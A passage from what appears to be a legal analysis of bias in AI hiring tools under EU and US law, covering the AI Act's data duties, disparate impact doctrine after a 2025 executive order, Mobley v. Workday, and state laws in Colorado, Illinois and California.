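An explanation can reveal that a score used the wrong facts, but it helps less against a poor prediction. Von Ungern-Sternberg notes that the right to correct inaccurate data generally covers only what someone can verify, such as a profile attached to the wrong person. A rejected borrower can hardly prove that they would have repaid. Some scholars therefore want a right to "reasonable inferences", which would require organisations to justify how they draw conclusions about people.

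The AI Act adds two relevant bans, both in force since February 2025. Article 5(1)(c) forbids social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to unfavourable treatment. The ban applies only if that treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate. It covers companies as well as governments. It could apply to a benefits agency that scored fraud risk from recipients' behaviour on social media, but probably not to one that compared declared income with tax records.

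Article 5(1)(d) forbids AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

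The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a police force can argue that its system also uses such facts. The ban also generally excludes systems that predict where crimes will happen, since they do not score individuals, and many benefit checks, since they concern administrative errors rather than crimes. Because simple hand-written rules may not count as AI, a profile like the one for student grants could escape both bans. Amnesty International's proposal would close all these gaps but would also stop any system that turned out to be fairer than the officials it replaced.

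### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would have relaxed Article 22 by allowing a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Another would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that it no longer covered some pseudonymised data.

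The member states have resisted parts of this. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The negotiating position that the Council agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

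The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl (2026) explains in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could rely on their "legitimate interest" even without pseudonymising the data, although people would keep a right to object. The campaign group noyb (2026) called this "digital expropriation" in the headline of its response. The right to object gives limited protection against profiling, because a model trained on other people's data can still profile someone who has kept their own data out of training.

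The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council will follow. Until the two agree on a new text, the current GDPR applies, including Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it.

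## Meeting the legal duties in the EU and the United States

European law regulates the data used to develop a hiring tool before the tool goes on sale, and the tool's effects on applicants afterwards. American federal law deals almost entirely with the effects, and the federal government stopped enforcing the rule against unintended discrimination in 2025.

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The company trained the tool on records of 100,000 people its customers had hired, using their supervisors' ratings as the label. At one large customer, the tool shortlists 23% of 8,000 majority applicants and 17% of 2,000 minority applicants, the same figures as for the retail chain's tool.

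### What a provider must do under Article 10

Hiring is on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system. Article 10 of the Act, as amended in July 2026, covers the data the company uses for training, validation (choosing between versions of a model) and testing. The duties below come from that article, and the last column lists evidence an inspector could reasonably expect.

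| Paragraph | Duty | Evidence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Manage the relevant design choices | A note on why the model predicts supervisors' ratings, and which other labels the company considered |
| 2(b) | Track the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it | The source, date and purpose of every batch of records |
| 2(c) | Control labelling, cleaning, updating and similar steps | Labelling instructions and a log of changes and deletions |
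| 2(d) | State assumptions about what the data measure | A comparison of the ratings with a second measure, such as sales |
| 2(e) | Assess whether there are enough suitable data | Headcounts by group and combination of groups |
| 2(f) | Examine the data for bias, especially where a system's outputs become later inputs | Test results with confidence intervals, and a mark on records of people whom an earlier version picked |
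| 2(g) | Detect, prevent and mitigate that bias | Each group's results before and after correction |
| 2(h) | Identify gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | A dated list of gaps, with a person responsible for each |
| 3 | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | A comparison of the data with the expected applicants |
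| 4 | Take account of the place and setting of use | Separate results for each country and type of job |

Paragraph 2(d) would have required the makers of the health-care software to write down their assumption that spending on patients measured their need for care.

The binding text of Article 10 requires data to be "free of errors" only "to the best extent possible", so one wrong date of birth does not put a company in breach. The Commission's online summary leaves out this qualification.

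If a developer builds a system without training a model, for example from hand-written rules, these duties apply only to its test data. The duties are less clear for a company that puts another firm's language model into a hiring tool and trains nothing itself. Such a company should at least prepare its test data to the full standard, since the duties cover test data whether or not they also cover the model's training data.

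The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the tool before it goes on sale. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

### Dates, standards and undefined terms

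These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for hiring and the other listed uses. Fazlioglu records in *Rewriting the rules of AI* that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The delay was largely due to missing technical standards. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that turn the Act's general wording into testable requirements, including one on dataset quality and one on managing bias. They missed their 2025 deadline, and both standards were still in preparation when the Commission proposed the delay that November. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets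 the duties it covers. A draft doesn't give this protection, but it is a sensible guide to what an inspector will ask.

Until then, companies have to interpret some vague terms themselves. Article 10 lists the harms that bias may cause but does not define bias or name a fairness measure, so the hiring company could test selection rates, true positive rates or both.

The Article also does not specify how far the company must reduce a bias. The company must take "appropriate measures", but cutting the 6-point gap to 3 points might or might not be enough. Its best defence is probably to set a written target before testing and give reasons for it.

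"Sufficiently representative" is even vaguer. Suppose people over 60 make up 6% of the applicants the company expects but only 3% of its records, or 3,000 records. That may be plenty for a model that compares qualifications with a job description, but a model that transcribes spoken interviews may need more than 3,000 recordings to cover older voices and regional accents. The Article refers to the people "in relation to whom" the provider intends to use the system, so the right comparison is with likely applicants rather than the whole population. The company may combine datasets to fill a gap.

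In the student thesis *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act is a product-safety law, which treats bias as a technical fault to reduce and leaves the question of whether someone suffered discrimination to older laws. That seems right, so a company that has completed every row of the table can still lose a discrimination case, and an applicant cannot win one merely by showing that a row is empty.

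### What general-purpose models must disclose

Many hiring tools now rely on a language model from another company. Under Article 53 of the Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must provide information about its training data to three audiences:

- The public gets a summary in a format set by the Commission. It lists the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, generally the top 10% of scraped domains by volume, and states whether the company used customers' data or text from other models.
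- Companies that build on the model get documentation that covers the type and origin of the data and how the maker cleaned and filtered them.
- The EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask for more, including how the maker selected the data and what methods it used to detect bias.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Free, open-source models are exempt from the last two unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

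The hiring company could not learn from any of this how the model treats names common in one ethnic group. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of such tools. They point out that the company selling the finished tool is responsible for its compliance, even if it cannot get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The hiring company should therefore ask for bias test results in its contract and run its own tests with matched résumés. It should repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model, because a new version may behave differently even if the model's name stays the same.

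### Proving indirect discrimination in Europe

A rejected applicant in the EU can sue the employer even if no one has breached the AI Act. In the first of the case's two stages, the applicant presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The two shortlisting rates would be good statistical evidence, because there are too many applicants for chance to plausibly explain the gap. European law has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule.

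The employer must then justify the practice. Choosing capable staff is a legitimate aim. To show that the tool is an appropriate way to pursue it, the employer needs evidence that people with high scores do the job better. It must also show that the tool is necessary because no less harmful method would achieve the same aim. Suppose the tool marks applicants down for career gaps, which are more common in the minority, and a version that ignores these gaps picks equally good staff. The employer would then struggle to defend the original.

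Most applicants never reach the first stage because they cannot see anyone else's results. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information. An older case, *Danfoss* (1989), may be more useful against an opaque model. Danfoss's staff could not work out how the company set their pay, and women earned less on average. The Court held that the employer had to prove its system was fair. A lawyer could make a similar argument about a score that no recruiter can explain, although the Court has not yet applied *Danfoss* to one.

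### Disparate impact in the United States

The American counterpart began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test, which excluded far more Black than white workers. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that this broke Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the rule into Title VII in 1991. A claim that reaches trial has three steps:

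1. **Disparity.** The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. It is not enough to show that the workforce has few minority members. For the hiring tool, the applicant could point to the two shortlisting rates, whose ratio of 0.74 falls below four-fifths. If the parts of a selection process cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII allows a court to treat the whole as one practice, which helps when nobody can tell which input lowered a score.
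2. **Business necessity.** The employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It usually offers a validation study that compares scores with later performance. A study that measures performance by the supervisors' ratings would be weak here, because the tool learned to predict those ratings and any prejudice in them. Sales or error rates would be better evidence.
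3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant can still win by identifying another practice that works equally well with less disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt. If the version that ignores career gaps shortlists 22% of majority and 21% of minority applicants and picks equally good staff, it would be a strong candidate.

The European and American tests are similar, but in Europe the employer has to show that no less harmful method would work, while in the United States the applicant has to find one, which is hard without access to the model. The developer can easily train several versions that predict equally well and compare the gaps between groups in each, and should do so before an opposing expert does.

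### The federal government's change of position

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. According to the order, as quoted by the Justice Department, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. The department and the EEOC then stopped using it in their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

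On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that almost every hiring method affects groups differently, so employers who fear liability will use race to even out the results. The government may not discriminate by race, and in the Office's view it may not push employers to do so either.

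Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and would read each step more narrowly:

| Step | Established test | Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
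|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A particular practice causes the gap | The applicant must give specific facts from the start and rule out causes outside the practice |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary |
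| Alternative | The applicant shows an equally effective practice with less impact, which the employer refuses to adopt | The applicant must prove with particular evidence that it is equally effective, including on cost |

Much of the first and third rows is already in the case law. The middle row would change the most, because a tool that predicts supervisors' ratings would almost certainly have some plausible connection with the job, so its maker could defend it without a validation study.

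A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion* (2026). They argue that Title VII has since 1964 also forbidden practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, so it was never only about motive. They add that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and on a recent ruling about electoral districts. In their view, disparate impact is one of the few rules that make employers check automated systems.

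The critics have the better argument about current law, because Congress put business necessity into the statute and "rational" is a much weaker word. The Office may still be right about where the Supreme Court is heading. Lawyers quoted by Bloomberg Government see the Office's opinion as preparation for asking the Court to revisit *Griggs*.

Until the Court or Congress acts, private suits continue. The opinion guides federal agencies, but it does not amend Title VII or bind judges. An applicant must first file a complaint with the EEOC and can then sue without its support. States can also enforce their own laws. An employer that stops testing now could later face a claim without figures to defend itself. Even so, labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had been asking for broad audits in recent years.

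In June 2026 the White House extended approval for the records required under the EEOC's selection guidelines until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026). But the federal agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding interpretive parts of the same guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the requirement that employers report the number of staff by race and sex. Even if that requirement ends, the counts would still be useful to a company that wants to know whether its tool discriminates.

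### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched test of these rules is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a maker of personnel software. Mobley sued in California in 2023, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Four people over 40 who joined the case say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. Workday calls the claims false. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and its tools do not make hiring decisions.

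No court has decided who is right. The rulings so far concern who may sue, under which laws and with what evidence.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because the customers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, as Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. The agent theory matters to every vendor because it could let a rejected applicant sue the vendor directly, when the applicant might otherwise have to sue hundreds of employers one by one.

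In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday can still argue that their situations are too different for one case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Workday then argued that federal age law protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading, but their rulings do not bind California judges. Lin ruled against the company in March 2026.

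On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's employment discrimination law, even for applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. She let them pursue a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring. She rejected both on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, so the ruling does not show that either was wrong.

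In the latest ruling, on 6 July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday could still raise that question in an appeal at the end of the case.

A ruling of 1 June may affect training data more than any of these. It held that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so Workday does not have to hand it over. Other companies now have a reason to run such tests through their lawyers, but a company generally cannot keep a test secret and also use it in court to prove that its tool is fair.

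### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was closer to Europe's approach. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have had to run risk management programmes and assess each system's impact, and companies would have had to tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

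The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* sets out its main duties:

- Developers must tell the organisations that use their tools about the intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.
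- An organisation must tell people that it uses such a tool, and must explain an adverse decision within 30 days.
- A person can correct wrong facts and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority and training to overrule the tool and must not simply defer to it.
- Developers and users must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

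Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, generally after allowing 60 days to fix a violation.

Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 law, and businesses pressed for changes. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, claiming that provisions of the law violated free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. But EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the replacement law removes the duty of care and the impact assessments, exempts many industries, and gives people no right to sue for breaches.

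EPIC's criticism is strong because explanations cannot replace testing. A rejected applicant may learn that the tool scored her low for a career gap, but not that it shortlists 17% of one group and 23% of another. Although she can correct a wrong employment date, the law does not require anyone to fix a score.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* points to a rule that may bring some of the testing back. In cases under the state's existing discrimination laws, courts will divide liability between the developer and the customer according to fault. A developer can be liable if the customer used the tool as intended, and neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. Both therefore have a reason to test and keep the results, but the strength of that reason depends on how often people sue, and most applicants do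 not know that a tool ranked them.

Two other states, Illinois and California, already have employment rules in force. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also notify workers and applicants when they use AI. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. A court there may consider whether a company tested for bias, how well and how recently, and what it did about the results. This gives companies a clearer incentive to examine training data than any of the other American rules discussed here.

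### When correcting data by race is itself open to challenge

In the United States, Title VII has forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer who finds a gap between racial groups in a hiring tool therefore very likely cannot close it by setting a different threshold for each group, even if that would equalise true positive rates.

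Reweighing is harder to classify, because it uses race to set the weights in the training data, but the resulting model scores every applicant by the same rule. *Ricci* gives it some support. The Supreme Court objected to discarding results after candidates had taken the exam, but accepted that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that is fair to everyone. Training a model resembles designing a test. However, the Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Taken literally, this view would cast doubt on searching for less discriminatory alternatives, which Title VII itself encourages.

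Employers also lost a defence against discrimination claims when the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action at the end of June 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that good-faith reliance on the guidelines no longer protects a company. Husch Blackwell notes that the Supreme Court decisions allowing some voluntary affirmative action programmes remain in force.

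Legal risk rises in roughly the same order as the technical drawbacks. Replacing a biased label is safest, since the company can justify the new label as a better measure of the job. Removing an irrelevant penalty for career gaps is nearly as safe. Reweighing by race needs legal advice and a written reason, and separate thresholds for each group are best avoided.

European courts also limit preferential treatment. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. Group thresholds could face the same objection. But the AI Act expressly requires providers to mitigate bias, and Article 4a lets them use ethnicity data to do it, so reweighing has a much stronger legal basis in the EU.

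### Orders to delete a model

A company that trains a model on data it had no right to use may have to delete the model as well as the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo storage app that it accused of misleading users about face recognition. The company had to delete the models it had built from users' photographs. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

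The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid dealt more directly with discrimination. The chain used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted customers whom the system had wrongly matched. According to the FTC, false matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them.

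These were settlements, so no court ruled on how far the agency's power extends. European regulators probably have a similar power. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if that was not enough, the whole dataset or the model.

Deletion orders mainly punish unlawful collection or use of data. A model trained on biased but lawfully obtained records would more often need correction. The orders still affect how a company should organise its training data. Suppose 2,000 of the hiring company's 100,000 records came from a customer with no right to share them. If the company knows which records they are, it can retrain without them. If it mixed them with the rest and kept no log, it might have to start again.

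### One hiring tool sold in both places

The hiring company can use much of the same evidence in the EU and the United States. It should keep these records:

- The origin of each batch of data, the permission to use it, and every model version trained on it. Article 10 requires most of this, and it limits the damage from a deletion order.
- A validation study for each type of job, based on something other than the ratings the tool learned from. An employer needs this to show business necessity in an American court and appropriateness in a European one.
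- The versions the company compared, with their accuracy, the gap between groups and the reason for its choice. This can prove that no better alternative was available, but it will do great harm in court if the company found one and ignored it.
- Results by group as anonymous totals, with confidence intervals, before and after each correction.
- Every correction, including whether it used ethnicity or sex, and why.
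- The instructions, limits and notices of changes sent to customers. In Colorado, a record of the intended uses will help to settle who is at fault.
- The tool's version, score and main reasons for each decision, so that a customer can explain a rejection.

EU law requires keeping the technical documentation for ten years, while the American rules above require keeping other records for three or four years. The company cannot keep everything for ten years, because the GDPR forbids storing applicants' personal data longer than necessary.

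The EU and American rules conflict more sharply over data on ethnicity. Article 4a requires the company to delete these data once it has corrected the bias, and not to share them with other parties. American employers often have to keep records of applicants' race, and may need them years later to defend against a claim. The company should therefore hold European and American records in separate systems with separate deletion dates, and compare only the totals.

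An American lawyer may advise a company to run its bias tests under legal privilege, as Workday did. But the AI Act requires the company to document its tests and lets authorities request the records, so it cannot keep all of them confidential. The company should write every European report assuming that an American plaintiff may read it.

The company may need two models. Suppose ignoring career gaps reduces the European gap from 6 points to 3, and reweighing by ethnicity would remove the rest. A European inspector could ask why the company had stopped at 3 points, while a rejected white applicant in Texas could cite the reweighing as evidence of discrimination. The company could sell the version that ignores career gaps in both places and add the reweighing only in Europe. It would then have to test and document each version separately, and explain to its American customers why they could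 not buy the fairer one.
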